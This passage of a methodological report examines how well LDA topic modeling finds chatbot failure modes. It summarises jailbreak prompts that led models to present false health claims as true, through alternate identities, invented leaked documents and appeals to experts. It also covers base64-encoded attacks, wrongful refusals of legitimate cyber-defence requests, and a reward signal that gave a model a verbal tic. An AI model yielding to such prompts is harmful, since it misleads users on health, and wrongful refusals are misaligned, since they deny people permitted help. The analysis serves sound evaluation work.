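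In Gensim, the Python library they used, the log_perplexity function returns a bound on the log-likelihood per word, so higher values are better. Since lower perplexity is better, anyone who takes the function's name literally will pick the lowest value and choose the model that predicts worst. It is unclear from the description of the method whether this happened here.

The researchers also added words such as "vaccine", "silver" and "hoax" to the stop words so that the topics would reflect a prompt's style of argument rather than its claim. This apparently did not work completely, because "hoax" is still among the ten leading words of four topics, and "vaccines", "babies" and three other words from the stop-word list also appear. The published table may come from a different run. If not, some of the types partly reflect the three claims.

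Hussain and colleagues named the LDA topics based on their leading words, then sorted every prompt by hand. When a prompt matched several names, they assigned it to the first one, based on the order of the relevant keywords. The counts therefore come from manual sorting, not from LDA. In the largest category, 32 prompts ask the model to consider an alternate reality or take on another identity. The next two categories are appeals to peer-reviewed sources and experts (16) and claims about leaked documents (15). The smallest categories have five prompts each.

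The largest type is so large because the researchers told the attacker model to focus on simulations, alternate identities and imaginary scenarios. "Imagine" is a leading word in half of the ten topics. The types are a fair description of what one model wrote under one set of instructions, but not of how people in general try to obtain health misinformation.

The next step is more useful to a developer because it connects the types to a separate judgement of what the models did. Hussain and colleagues ran every prompt three times on each of three models. One of the three, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then judged whether each reply contained misinformation, including its own replies. The success rate varied widely by type of prompt, from 94% for leaked documents to 59% for stories about a health crisis, but only from 83% to 85% by claim. This suggests that the types captured something that affects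 a model's behaviour. But the crisis type has just six prompts, so a single prompt that never worked would lower its rate by 17 percentage points. Although the collection is called a "successful prompt dataset", the full set worked in only 86% of the new runs on GPT-3.5.

Even the reliable differences are in how the attacker asked. The model presented a false health claim as true whether the prompt cited leaked documents or an imaginary world. In this report's terms, Hussain and colleagues found up to nine attack strategies and one failure mode, which they had chosen in advance.

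Hussain and colleagues also used LDA to compare 96 of their attack prompts with 96 WildChat messages on related health subjects. The WildChat topics covered subjects such as fitness, social media and the spread of disease, while the attack topics were full of arguments and appeals to authority. They hope such differences could help filter out malicious prompts. However, one model wrote all the attacks to the same brief, while WildChat's messages come from many people with many purposes. LDA might separate the two collections just as clearly if the attacks were harmless essays by the same model.

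### Ordinary conversations

Studies of ordinary chat logs usually aim to find out what people use chatbots for, rather than how chatbots fail. In *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data*, Deng, Zhao and Huang (2023) analysed 87,957 conversations that people had published through the browser extension ShareGPT by June 2023. They chose five topics after considering both how easy the results were to visualise and their coherence, a score for how often a topic's leading words occur together in documents. They describe the main themes as programming, finance, international news, and communication or writing.

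Deng and colleagues also fitted LDA separately to the conversations from before April 2023 and those from April to June. One topic in the earlier group has "Russian" and "Ukrainian" among its leading words, and the topic they match with it in the later group includes "Messi" and "Korean". They conclude that users' interest in the news had shifted from the war in Ukraine to a football match between Argentina and Korea.

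This is doubtful because, apart from two football words, the later topic's leading words are "URL", "result", "search", "query", "write", "web", "provided" and a stray "e". These look like parts of a template, probably one that a browser extension used to paste search results into a prompt. When Deng and colleagues fitted LDA to both groups together, neither the war nor the football appeared among any topic's leading words, but one topic had "date", "URL", "result", "search", "using", "subject", "query", "web", "provided" and "current". The supposed shift in the news may therefore largely reflect a prompt format that many users shared.

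Student projects have applied LDA to WildChat too. One looked at English conversations of at least five exchanges by users in the United States and obtained 50 topics, including one about jailbreaking. A safety team would want to read the conversations in that topic, but the topic doesn't show how often the jailbreaks worked. Another project divided about 17,000 English conversations into 17 time segments covering a year and ran LDA on each. Nearly 40% of the resulting topics concerned creative writing, such as character development and fight scenes. Because this figure counts topics rather than conversations, it depends partly on how finely LDA divided the stories.

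Developers of specialised chatbots have used LDA in a similar way. *Dual-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot for Women’s Health (HerCare)* describes a test with 243 women, in which each woman's whole conversation was one document. The topics were health subjects, such as menstrual pain, birth control and stress. The researchers used them to compare the tone of questions and replies, and found that the chatbot's replies were strongly positive on every subject, even when the users' messages were negative. They did not formally check whether the replies were factually accurate. The birth control topic might therefore have the same leading words whether the chatbot's advice was excellent or dangerous.

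Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025) came a little closer to studying a chatbot's behaviour in *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*. They fitted six topics to the conversation logs of 41 university instructors who had used a chatbot for teaching advice, then compared topic shares between its two versions, one that asked short questions and one that gave long answers with stories and examples. A comparison like this could help a developer see what changes between two releases. Here, though, the versions also ran on different models, Llama 2 and ChatGPT, so the topic shares alone cannot show whether the conversational style or the model made the difference.

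### Topics in the model's own words

If failures affect the words a chatbot uses, its replies are the obvious place to look. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) fitted 30 topics to the replies from 10,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. They used the replies because these produced more coherent topics than the users' messages, probably because a chatbot writes more uniformly than many different users do. They removed duplicate documents and conversations whose prompts began identically, but did not remove stop words before fitting the topic model.

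One of their topics has "cannot", "sorry", "language", "AI", "model" and "provide" among its ten leading words, which clearly come from refusals. The annotators found both creative writing and requests for information among the ten conversations in which the topic was most prominent, so it was not limited to one subject. Another topic, led by "may", "would" and "could", with "however" and "might" further down, perhaps reflects the chatbot's hedging. Most of the other 28 topics are about subjects such as computer code, stories, games and business.

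The refusal topic is the best evidence in any of these studies that LDA can pick up something a model does. But a chatbot may use the same apology when it rightly declines to write malware and when it wrongly declines to write a love poem. LDA was fitted only to the replies, so someone has to read the requests to tell which refusals are failures. The opposite failure, in which the chatbot writes the malware, would probably end up in one of the topics about code.

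Mireshghallah and colleagues did not need to settle this because they were studying the personal information users disclose and wanted a varied set of conversations to read. They read the ten most typical conversations for each of the 30 topics and drew up a list of 21 tasks, including jailbreaking. They then had GPT-4 label 5,000 other conversations with these tasks, without using the topics again.

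This use of LDA is modest but sensible, because the topics do not have to mean anything as long as they differ enough to make the sample more varied than a random one. A developer looking for failures could also read the most typical conversations from each topic. It would make sense to add some conversations that fit the topics badly, since a strange failure may not fit any topic well.

### Requests, and the people who sorted them

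Apart from the refusals and perhaps the hedging, almost everything LDA found in these collections describes the subject, format or strategy of a request. This is partly because of which documents the researchers chose. Toyer and colleagues and Hussain and colleagues gave LDA only the attacks, and only successful ones, so there were no failed attempts to contrast with them. Mireshghallah and colleagues got a topic about the chatbot's behaviour by using its replies, but most of their topics still followed what users had asked for, because a reply to a question about code is mostly code.

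People also did much of the grouping. It is hard to know how much LDA contributed to the lists of attack strategies, because nobody compared them with lists people made without it. Hussain and colleagues had compiled ten types of jailbreak prompt from earlier research before they wrote their own, and some of the types they reported, such as alternate realities, closely resemble strategies they had tested at that stage. In the game, players knew which tricks worked because they were using them.

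A fair test of LDA would take little work. One group could read 410 attacks chosen with the help of LDA, and another could read 410 chosen at random. If both groups found much the same strategies, LDA would have added little. If the first group found more of the rare ones, that would be a good reason to use LDA to decide what to read.

Some researchers have since used BERTopic, which relies on embeddings, instead of LDA. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) used it to group Anthropic's red-team transcripts, and *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) applied it to exchanges from a set of 103,248. Both studies also mainly sorted what people had asked for, so switching methods does not by itself identify failure modes.

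## What is lost when word order and speakers are ignored?

LDA treats the words in a document as exchangeable, so shuffling them changes nothing. Little is lost when the goal is to find subjects. The dragon prompt is clearly about fantasy fiction in any order, and *Generalized Optimal Linear Orders* (2021) notes the argument that word order within sentences hardly matters when the aim is to represent whole documents. Order and speaker matter more for finding failures, which often depend on who did what and when.

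"The user insisted and the assistant refused" has the same bag of words as "The assistant insisted and the user refused". The first could describe a model that rightly declined to write malware, and the second could describe a model that kept pushing unwanted advice.

Negation causes a similar problem. "The mushroom is safe, not poisonous" and "The mushroom is poisonous, not safe" have the same bag of words, though believing the wrong one could be fatal. Often a negation adds only one token, as in "You should not take these two medicines together". If "not" is removed as a stop word, this sentence and its opposite become identical before LDA runs.

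An analyst who treats a whole conversation as one document usually loses the speaker labels. Then "Sorry, I can't do that" could be a model refusing to translate a letter or a user turning down the model's suggestion to see a doctor.

The order of turns can also determine whether there was a failure. Suppose a model says that a bridge opened in 1912, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the model apologises and changes the year to 1915. In another conversation, the model starts with 1915 and changes it to 1912 after the same question. If the wording is otherwise the same, the two conversations have identical bags of words. But if the bridge opened in 1915, the first model corrected a mistake and the second abandoned a right answer under mild pressure.

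Several of the failure types that Potts and Sudhof use depend on order in this way. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reprints their definitions. In "the drift", the replies move away from what the user wanted. In "the death spiral", the user keeps correcting the model, but its output stays much the same. In "the contradiction unravel", the model says one thing and later the opposite, without acknowledging the change. A bag of words might contain the words of both statements, but it doesn't record that one followed the other without explanation.

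### Which failures leave words behind?

Some failures would be hard to find even if word order were kept. If a model gives a dose of 400 milligrams instead of 40, only one number is wrong, and nothing about "400" marks it as an error. The false claim "Sydney is the capital of Australia" uses the same ordinary vocabulary as a true sentence about Australia. A skipped step is even harder to find because there is no wrong word to detect. Instructions for changing a tyre that omit loosening the nuts look like any other text about tyres, unless the reader already knows that step is needed.

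Refusals, apologies and leaked boilerplate are more promising. A cover letter that contains "as an AI language model" has plainly gone wrong. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) lists phrases for detecting refusals, including "I cannot", "I'm unable", "My apologies" and "an AI language model". The list also includes "I don't", which occurs in many helpful replies, so human judges also reviewed the responses.

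Phrase matching does fairly well on clear cases. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two automatic detectors on replies to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test for excessive caution. Where the human annotators agreed, phrase matching gave the same answer as they did on 90.0% of replies, and a trained classifier did so on 96.3%. But phrase matching has an advantage over LDA because it looks for "I cannot" as a unit.

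The text of a request does not always show whether refusing it was right. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Their detector counted 291 refusals, which were mistakes because every request came from a legitimate defender. But attackers also ask how a piece of malware stays on a machine, and refusing them would often be correct. Models refused 30.5% of the prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. From this pattern, LDA might well form a topic that combines hacking terms with apologies. The topic would be worth reading, but it would look much the same in a log of attackers' requests.

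Newer models can also refuse and help in the same reply. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training GPT-5 to give as much safe help as it can instead of either complying or refusing. In its example, a user asks for the electrical details of igniting a firework. The reply begins "Sorry", declines to give the figures, then points to safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. LDA is useful here because it could assign the reply partly to a refusal topic and partly to a fireworks topic, though these shares wouldn't show whether the help was any good.

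Occasionally, the fault is the overuse of a particular word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Replies in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per reply as in other replies. The company traced the habit to a reward signal used in training that personality.

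This success came from counting words, not from topic modeling. The company counted "goblin" because a safety researcher had noticed the word a few times and asked for it to be checked. LDA would probably have put "goblin" in the same topic as "dragon" and "castle", and one mention in a long answer about code would barely have changed that answer's topic shares. The counts also had to be checked against the text. The investigation found that "raccoon", "troll" and "pigeon" were also verbal tics of the model, but most of its uses of "frog" were legitimate.

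### When one word appears ten times

Once a word has appeared in a document, it is more likely to appear there again, a tendency called burstiness. A user who mentions an invoice will probably mention it several times. LDA can account for this repetition only indirectly, through the document's topic shares. *Accounting for Burstiness in Topic Models* (Doyle and Elkan, 2009) gives the example of a sports topic in which "rugby" and "hockey" are equally common. Under LDA, seeing "rugby" once raises the chance of "hockey" as much as it raises the chance of another "rugby". In a real article, another "rugby" is much more likely than "hockey".

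LDA also treats each repetition of a word as new evidence for a topic. Suppose "invoice" is twice as likely under topic 1 as under topic 2, and the two topics are otherwise equally plausible. One occurrence gives odds of 2 to 1 for topic 1. If all the occurrences share one topic, ten give odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. A pasted error log that repeats such a word 40 times would raise the odds above a trillion to one, although the later repetitions add very little information about the conversation.

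Doyle and Elkan's remedy is to draw a separate version of each topic for every document. The general sports topic still covers both games, but one document's version may lean heavily towards rugby and another's towards hockey. Their sampler gives topic k the weight

(n_dk + αₖ) × (n_dkw + β_kw) / (n_dk + Bₖ)

As before, n_dk is the number of other tokens in the document that belong to topic k. The new count, n_dkw, is how many of those are the word w, whereas the corresponding count in ordinary LDA covers the whole log. Information about the rest of the log now comes through β_kw, which has a different value for each word in each topic. Bₖ is the sum of these values for topic k. The software has to learn the values by alternating between sampling the topics and adjusting the parameters.

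Suppose that β_kw for "invoice" is 2 in topic 1 and 1 in topic 2, and that Bₖ is the same for both. The first occurrence again favours topic 1 by 2 to 1. The second favours it by only 3 to 2, because the count for both topics now includes the first. The tenth favours it by only 11 to 10. Multiplying the ten ratios gives odds of 11 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1. The reduction depends on the parameters, and with values of 200 and 100 the odds would still exceed 800 to 1.

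The two researchers tested this on 390 papers from a machine learning conference and on 501 days of S&P 500 share prices. For the share prices, each day was a document, and each "word" was a company with a plus or minus sign, repeated once for every percentage point its price moved. On the papers, the new model predicted unseen documents better than LDA at every number of topics tested. On the share prices, it did best with seven topics, though LDA overtook it somewhere above 100 topics. *Word burstiness, topic models, and perplexity*, a web page about the model, reports that another group later found the model had the lowest perplexity of five topic models.

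Some of the gain may come from the richer β values rather than from handling burstiness. Doyle and Elkan acknowledge this and suggest a comparison with a version of LDA that has a β for each word. The papers averaged more than 1,300 words. A ten-word prompt has hardly any repeated words to discount, so the remedy makes most sense for long replies, code and pasted text.

Discounting repetition could also hide failures in which a model repeats itself, such as getting stuck in a loop or giving the same answer after every correction. It would be sensible to measure repetition separately.

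### Prompts that are too short and transcripts that are too long

LDA learns from words that appear together, and short prompts contain few word pairs. Removing "my" from "Fix my code" leaves two tokens, which make one pair. The nine tokens of the dragon prompt make 36 pairs, and a passage of 150 tokens makes 11,175.

More documents can make up for this only to some extent. Tang, Meng and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the Limiting Factors of Topic Modeling via Posterior Contraction Analysis*, studied how fast LDA's estimated topics approach the true ones when LDA's assumptions hold. For D documents of N tokens each, they proved that the error shrinks at least as fast as a constant multiple of

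√(log D / D + log N / N + log N / D)

This holds if N and D grow together in a suitable way and the analyst knows either the true number of topics or that the topics are well separated. The middle term does not depend on D, so the formula guarantees little improvement from adding more very short prompts. Long documents can't make up for a shortage of documents, because the first term depends only on D.

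The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, and the actual error with short documents can be lower. Tang and colleagues ran one simulation with three true topics and documents of just five tokens. When they set K to three, the error fell at close to the best possible rate as they added documents. When they set K to five, it fell far more slowly, roughly as (log D / D) raised to a power between 0.1 and 0.4. At a power of 0.1, halving the error takes more than a thousand times as many documents. An analyst with a log of one-line prompts should therefore be especially wary of choosing too many topics.

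For real collections, they advise using thousands of documents, avoiding very short ones, and setting α to about 0.1 if each document probably has few topics. In their own tests, they joined all of a person's tweets into one long document. Doing the same with a user's prompts would give LDA longer documents, but its topics might then describe people instead of conversations.

Another option is to return to one topic per document. In *Short Text Topic Modeling Techniques, Applications, and Performance*, Qiang, Qian and colleagues (2019) compared LDA with eight models designed for short texts. The six collections included tweets, search results and question titles, and their average text length ranged from 5 to 14 words. The researchers scored how well each model's groups matched known categories, with 1 as a perfect match. LDA averaged 0.542, and a model with one topic per text averaged 0.590.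 Most of the difference came from the search results and question titles, and LDA was very slightly ahead on tweets and image captions. The known categories were mainly subjects, so the scores are weak evidence of whether either model would find failures.

In a long agent transcript, a failure can take up very little of the text. An agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands, reading files and using other tools, and its transcript may contain all of these along with the user's request and the model's comments. If the agent deletes the wrong folder with a 12-token command in a transcript of 40,000 tokens, the command makes up 0.03% of the document. LDA also works best when each document contains only a few of the topics. If every transcript mixes planning, code, error messages and web pages, the words from all four appear together in every document, and LDA has less evidence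 for separating them.

Tang and colleagues report that LDA gives comparable topics when fitted to a random sample of the words in each very long document. Sampling saves computing time but is a poor way to look for a rare mistake, because the sample will probably miss it. They mention earlier work that split digital books into pages. An analyst could similarly divide an agent's transcript into steps.

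### Several languages, code and encoded text

LDA has no information about which words in different languages mean the same thing. "Sorry" and the Spanish "lo siento" rarely appear in the same conversation, so the counts don't connect them. A log with refusals in five languages might produce five refusal topics. If K is small, a rarer language may instead get a single topic that mixes its refusals, recipes and homework. Translation requests, however, can join two languages in one topic.

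Preparation must also differ by language. An English stop-word list leaves in the German "die", which means "the", and a reviewer who sees it at the top of a topic could easily misread it as the English verb. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so software that splits text at spaces may turn a whole sentence into one token. Potts and Sudhof avoided most of these problems by using only WildChat's English conversations, which left out 561,287 others. Fitting a separate model to each language keeps those conversations, but someone must match the topics across languages. Machine translation allows a single model for all languages, but it may add mistakes to the conversations or remove mistakes that were there.

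In code, much of the meaning depends on punctuation and order. A loop that runs one time too many may differ from a correct one only by an equals sign, which many tokenisers discard. Even if the punctuation is kept, "total - discount" and "discount - total" contain the same tokens, though their results have opposite signs.

Encoding can hide even the subject of a prompt. Base64, a common way of writing data using 64 characters, turns "cat" into "Y2F0". With a space in front, it becomes "IGNhdA==", so two encoded prompts about cats may share no tokens. A custom tokeniser like the one for Tensor Trust can pick out strings that recur exactly, but not variants like these. Decoding the text first solves the problem if the software recognises the encoding. The analyst should record that the text was encoded, since this may be part of the attack.

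### Putting some of the order back

The simplest way to restore some word order is to count short sequences of words, called n-grams, as well as single words. Pairs are enough for the sentence about insisting and refusing, because "assistant refused" and "user refused" become different tokens. But "Ignore the list and print the rules" shares five of its six pairs with "Ignore the rules and print the list", and differs only in having "list and" instead of "rules and". Telling these two apart in a useful way takes sequences of three, such as "ignore the rules". In "I do not think that this is safe", connecting "not" with "safe" takes a sequence of six.

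Modelling longer sequences quickly takes more computation, because a vocabulary of 1,000 words has a million possible pairs and a billion possible triples. *Multi-GPU Distributed Parallel Bayesian Differential Topic Modelling* (2015) notes that most n-grams also recur too rarely for a topic model to learn much from them. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) describes a compromise that needs less computation, in which the analyst adds only selected phrases to the vocabulary and otherwise runs the model as usual. For a chat log, "cannot help" and "language model" would be obvious choices, but choosing phrases by hand favours failures that the analyst already has in mind.

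Other models build word order into the topics. Wallach (2006), in *Topic Modeling*, made each word depend on the previous word as well as on the topic. On two collections of 150 documents, this predicted text better than a model based on single words, and common function words dominated the topics less. However, each topic then needs a probability for every pair of words. In *Topical N-grams*, by Wang, McCallum and Wei, the model infers whether each word forms a phrase with the previous one. *Visualizing Topics with Multi-Word Expressions* (2009) instead fits ordinary LDA and looks for phrases afterwards. This makes the topics easier to name and keeps the fitting simple, but it can't recover distinctions lost in the fitting.

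Speaker information is easier to keep than word order. The software can give "sorry" a different token depending on whether it comes from the user, the assistant, or text that an agent reads from a tool. Potts and Sudhof's signals also separate user from model, with 50 for the model's behaviour and 13 for the user's. Tagging every word can double the vocabulary and leaves fewer examples of each token. It would often be better to tag only words whose meaning depends on the speaker, such as apologies and refusals, and leave words like "dragon" untagged. The tags will still be wrong when a user pastes in an earlier reply from the model.

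Word pairs and speaker tags don't help much with the bridge, because the model gives both years in the same phrasing. Splitting the conversation by turn does help, since the last reply then contains 1912 in one case and 1915 in the other. It can also show roughly where a drift began, if the topic shares change from one reply to the next. But each document becomes shorter, which brings back the problems of short prompts, and a reply such as "Yes, both" makes little sense without the question. Numbering the replies and linking each to the full conversation lets a reviewer recover the context, though the reviewer would still have to find out when the bridge opened.

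## What happens when the same users and the same text keep coming back?

Suppose one chatbot log contains 300 requests from one user for limericks about their cat, and another contains 300 requests for poems about cats, each from a different person. LDA receives 300 documents either way. In the second log, the repeated pairing of "cat" and "rhyme" is evidence about what people in general ask for, but in the first it is evidence about one person, and requests after the first few dozen add very little.

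LDA can't distinguish one person's repeated prompts from similar prompts that many people wrote independently, because it assumes that documents are connected only by the topics they share. The model doesn't record who wrote a prompt or where its text came from. A template that 300 people paste into the chatbot causes the same problem, because one person wrote it and the others only chose to use it.

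Repeated users and text can cause two problems. LDA may use up a topic on a repeated name, such as Biscuit, or on the wording of a template. The analyst may also be far too confident about how common a topic is, even when the topic is general, such as poems about pets. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other, because a log could have sensible topics throughout while most of its pet poems come from a single household.

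### A few people write a lot

Public collections vary widely in how many conversations they have per person. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) compares the collection it introduced with LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has a million conversations from websites where people try out language models. The table adds Anthropic's red-team collection and WildChat-4.8M, the later release of WildChat that Hicke and Tomlinson studied.

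| Collection | Conversations | Users | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (2024) | 1,039,785 | 204,736 network addresses | 5.1 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 210,479 network addresses | 4.8 |
| WildChat-4.8M | about 3.2 million | about 1.83 million network addresses | 1.7 |
| Anthropic red-team collection | 38,961 | 324 crowdworkers | 120 |

Averages per user don't show how much of the text comes from a few heavy users. In the Anthropic collection, Ganguli and colleagues report that about 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks, which is more than 600 each. In WildChat-4.8M, Hicke and Tomlinson set aside 3,099 addresses that had more than 161 conversations or seemed to belong to shared networks. These were 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for 21% of the conversations.

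An IP address also doesn't reliably identify one person. Everyone in a university library may share an address, and someone's phone may change addresses on the walk home. Zhao and colleagues noticed addresses changing in the middle of conversations.

People also tend to reuse their own phrasing, which makes their prompts more alike than the topics would suggest. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied a version of WildChat that separates what a user asks for from the phrasing around it. Its 2,032 most regular users accounted for 59,017 of the conversations. They kept making new kinds of request, roughly two for every three conversations, but settled on two to four ways of phrasing them within about five conversations. The researchers also measured the distance between embeddings of the phrasing, where 0 means identical. It was 0.08 to 0.11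 between one person's successive prompts, compared with about 0.156 between different people's prompts.

One user in the data kept adding "simple words only" to unrelated requests, including one for a story and one for an explanation of an article. This one person's habit produced a set of words that recurs across subjects, which is the pattern an analyst might hope to see from a failure mode.

Copied text is even more concentrated. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if at least 99 others began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which accounted for 39% of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M. The most common, with 200,698 conversations, sets up a playful character for a group chat in a game. The next, with 145,547, asks for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The true share is probably higher than 39%, because the rule misses short templates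 and those in which the part that varies comes early.

### Topics that describe an author

*Authorless Topic Models* (Thompson and Mimno, 2018) measures how often LDA's topics merely describe where the text came from. Its first example is a topic led by "Harry", "Ron" and "Hermione". These names make an excellent topic by LDA's standards because they constantly occur together and rarely appear elsewhere, but the topic only identifies which books belong to the Harry Potter series and doesn't reveal themes such as friendship or magic.

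The study used 1,206 science-fiction novels by 245 authors and about 52,000 opinions from the supreme courts of the 50 US states. The novels were split into about 327,000 pages, with each page treated as a document, and each court was treated as an "author". The court opinions are a useful comparison because they contain no invented names, though they do contain regional vocabulary such as "Denver" and "Boulder".

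The simplest of their three measures is author entropy, which shows how evenly a topic's tokens are spread over authors. Let N(k) be the number of tokens in topic k, and N(k, a) the number of those that come from author a. Then P(a | k) = N(k, a) / N(k), and the entropy is

H(k) = −∑ₐ P(a | k) log₂ P(a | k)

If one author supplies every token, the entropy is 0. If eight authors supply equal amounts, it is 3, because 2³ = 8.

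Low entropy is not always a problem. A novel about a sea captain will use far more words about ships than a novel with one sailor in it, but both may use these words in the same way. Thompson and Mimno therefore also measure whether the topic's content depends on its main author. They delete that author's tokens, recalculate the word probabilities, and compare the new list with the old one. With N(w, k) for the number of tokens of word w in topic k, and a* for the main author, the new probability is

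P(w | k, without a*) = [N(w, k) − N(w, k, a*)] / [N(k) − N(k, a*)]

The comparison uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and, in its usual form, 1 when they have no words in common.

That measure can miss a topic that a small group of authors dominates. The third measure handles this by giving every author equal weight, however much each one wrote:

P(w | k, balanced) ∝ ∑ₐ N(w, k, a) / N(k, a)

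A large divergence between this list and the original means authors use the topic in different ways. The table gives results for five topics from a 250-topic model of the novels.

| First words of the topic | Author entropy | Divergence without the main author | Divergence with authors balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| school, professor, work, university | 6.79 | 0.00067 | 0.017 |
| jack, emma, malenfant, trip | 5.44 | 0.043 | 0.17 |
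| robot, robots, andrew, human | 3.42 | 0.080 | 0.16 |
| old, night, yes, cried | 2.32 | 0.067 | 0.083 |
| f'lar, lessa, weyr, robinton | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The school topic is spread across authors as widely as if 111 of them had contributed equally. The last topic consists of names and settings from Anne McCaffrey's novels, so its source is obvious. The robot topic mostly reflects Isaac Asimov, but this is easier to miss because it looks like a general topic about artificial intelligence. The topic led by "jack" and "emma" has high entropy only because it combines characters from several authors, as the balanced measure shows.

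Thompson and Mimno report that 30% to 50% of the topics in the two collections were tied to a source, regardless of the number of topics. Elsewhere, they say that the proportion for the novels was over half at every size from 125 to 1,000 topics. So an analyst can't solve the problem by raising K. Presumably the extra topics go partly to general themes and partly to the next most distinctive author.

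Reading the word lists and measuring coherence are also unreliable checks. "Harry", "Ron" and "Hermione" score very well on coherence because they constantly appear on the same pages, and a topic about Biscuit would score well for the same reason.

### Thinning the over-used words

Deleting words that only one or a few authors use barely helped, because authors also overuse common words. Frank Herbert's *Dune* contains "sandworm", which is Herbert's own word, but it also contains "desert" and "Paul". Deleting "desert" from Herbert's pages would be a mistake, because the book is about a desert.

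Thompson and Mimno thin such words instead. For each word, they calculate how often each author uses it, and fit a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for positive quantities) to those frequencies. They then find the cutoff that an author's frequency should exceed only 5% of the time. If an author's frequency f is above the cutoff f*, the software deletes each occurrence with probability

1 − f* / f

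If the cutoff for "desert" is 0.1% of tokens and Herbert's frequency is 0.5%, the software deletes each occurrence of the word in Herbert's text with probability 0.8, which brings the expected frequency down to the cutoff. It doesn't delete the word from other authors' text.

Thinning greatly reduced the number of author-specific topics on all three measures. Average coherence rose for the novels and held steady for the courts. About half of the topics in the thinned model had no close match in the original, and some of these were useful, including a robot topic that drew on several authors and a topic about magic and witchcraft. "Witch" was not among the top 20 words of any topic in ten runs of the original 250-topic model.

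The thinning has to happen before the model is fitted. When Thompson and Mimno instead fitted LDA to the full text and deleted the same tokens afterwards, more than a fifth of the topics were still dominated by a single author. In the worst case, one author supplied 96.4% of a topic's tokens. Even with thinning beforehand, one topic specific to Asimov remained.

An analyst could use the same three measures on a chat log, with users or templates in place of authors. I expect them to work well on the Anthropic collection, where the most prolific workers each wrote hundreds of attacks.

 

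Thinning is harder to apply to chat logs. The science-fiction authors averaged more than 1,300 pages, enough to estimate how often each one uses a word. A WildChat user averages five conversations, and in a nine-token prompt every word has a frequency of at least 11%, so nearly every word would look over-used. Thinning could also erase evidence of a failure. If one user keeps running into wrongful refusals, "sorry" will be unusually common in that user's conversations, and thinning will delete most occurrences of the word.

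### Copied articles and pasted openings

In *Quantifying the Effects of Text Duplication on Semantic Models*, Schofield, Thompson and Mimno (2017) tested how copied text affects LDA by adding it to clean collections. They used 25,000 *New York Times* articles and 25,000 Spanish newswires from Reuters, after removing existing duplicates. In one set of tests, they chose up to 10% of the documents and included as many as eight copies of each.

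LDA predicted the copied documents much better. Its fit to the unrepeated documents barely worsened when the researchers copied 1% of the collection or less. In a more extreme test, they copied one document out of 2,500. The fit to the others barely changed until there were 4,096 copies, which outnumbered the other documents.

With 80 topics, extra copies significantly increased the proportion of the topics' leading words that came from the copied documents. Reviewers looking for failures read these word lists, so repeated text can make the topics less useful to them even when the model's perplexity on unrepeated text stays about the same.

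The researchers also added a fixed opening to some documents, which is closer to using a prompt template. One opening was the first 100 words of "Lorem ipsum", a standard filler text. LDA mostly confined it to a few topics. When 10% of the newswires had this opening, it took up one topic in models with 5 to 40 topics, and an average of three in models with 320. When 1% had it, it reliably got its own topic only in models with at least 80 topics.

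The other opening was a real document from the same collection. It shared vocabulary with the other documents, so LDA had more trouble separating it. In models with 20 topics, documents with this opening had more scattered topic shares when the opening was rare than when it was common, probably because there were too few examples for LDA to give it a topic. Documents that opened with mock Latin had more scattered shares when that opening was common.

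Schofield and colleagues conclude that an analyst can often leave copied text in if the model has many topics for each repeated string and the string's vocabulary is distinctive. They suggest fitting slightly more topics than needed and ignoring the one or two that describe copies. If the copied text spreads into more topics than that, the analyst should remove it and fit the model again.

A chat log can easily break both conditions. WildChat-4.8M has 774 templates, far more than the 50 or 100 topics an analyst might choose, and many are in ordinary English. A template may also be nearly the whole prompt, whereas a news article with a hundred words of filler added is still mostly original text.

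### What is another conversation from the same user worth?

Now suppose that the topics are fine and the analyst wants to know how common one of them is. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from each household. Their usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike one user's conversations are. If they are no more alike than conversations picked at random, ρ is 0 and the design effect is 1. If each user's conversations are all the same in the respect that matters, ρ is 1 and the design effect is m.

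Suppose a log has 10,000 conversations, 20 from each of 500 users, and the within-user correlation ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the log estimates a topic's frequency about as precisely as 10,000 / 6.7, or about 1,500, independent conversations would. If 10% of the conversations belong to a topic, the usual 95% interval for its true frequency is 9.4% to 10.6%, and the corrected interval is about 8.5% to 11.5%.

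Collecting more conversations from the same users hardly helps. As m grows, the effective number of conversations approaches the number of users divided by ρ, which is 500 / 0.3, or about 1,667. Twenty conversations from each user already bring it to about 1,500, and even a million in total would leave it below 1,667. To raise it much further, the developer needs new users.

The value of 0.3 is only illustrative, and ρ differs between topics. It might be close to 0 for greetings, which everyone uses, and much higher for a specialised job that a few people do every day.

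The formula also assumes that every user has the same number of conversations, which is far from true in most logs. A common approximation replaces m with a size-weighted average, which is the expected number of conversations from the user behind a randomly chosen conversation. In the Anthropic collection, the plain average is 120 attacks per worker. If 50 workers made 80% of the attacks in equal shares, and the other workers split the rest equally, the weighted average would be about 504. With ρ at 0.3 again, the effective number of attacks would fall from about 1,060 to about 260, out of 38,961.

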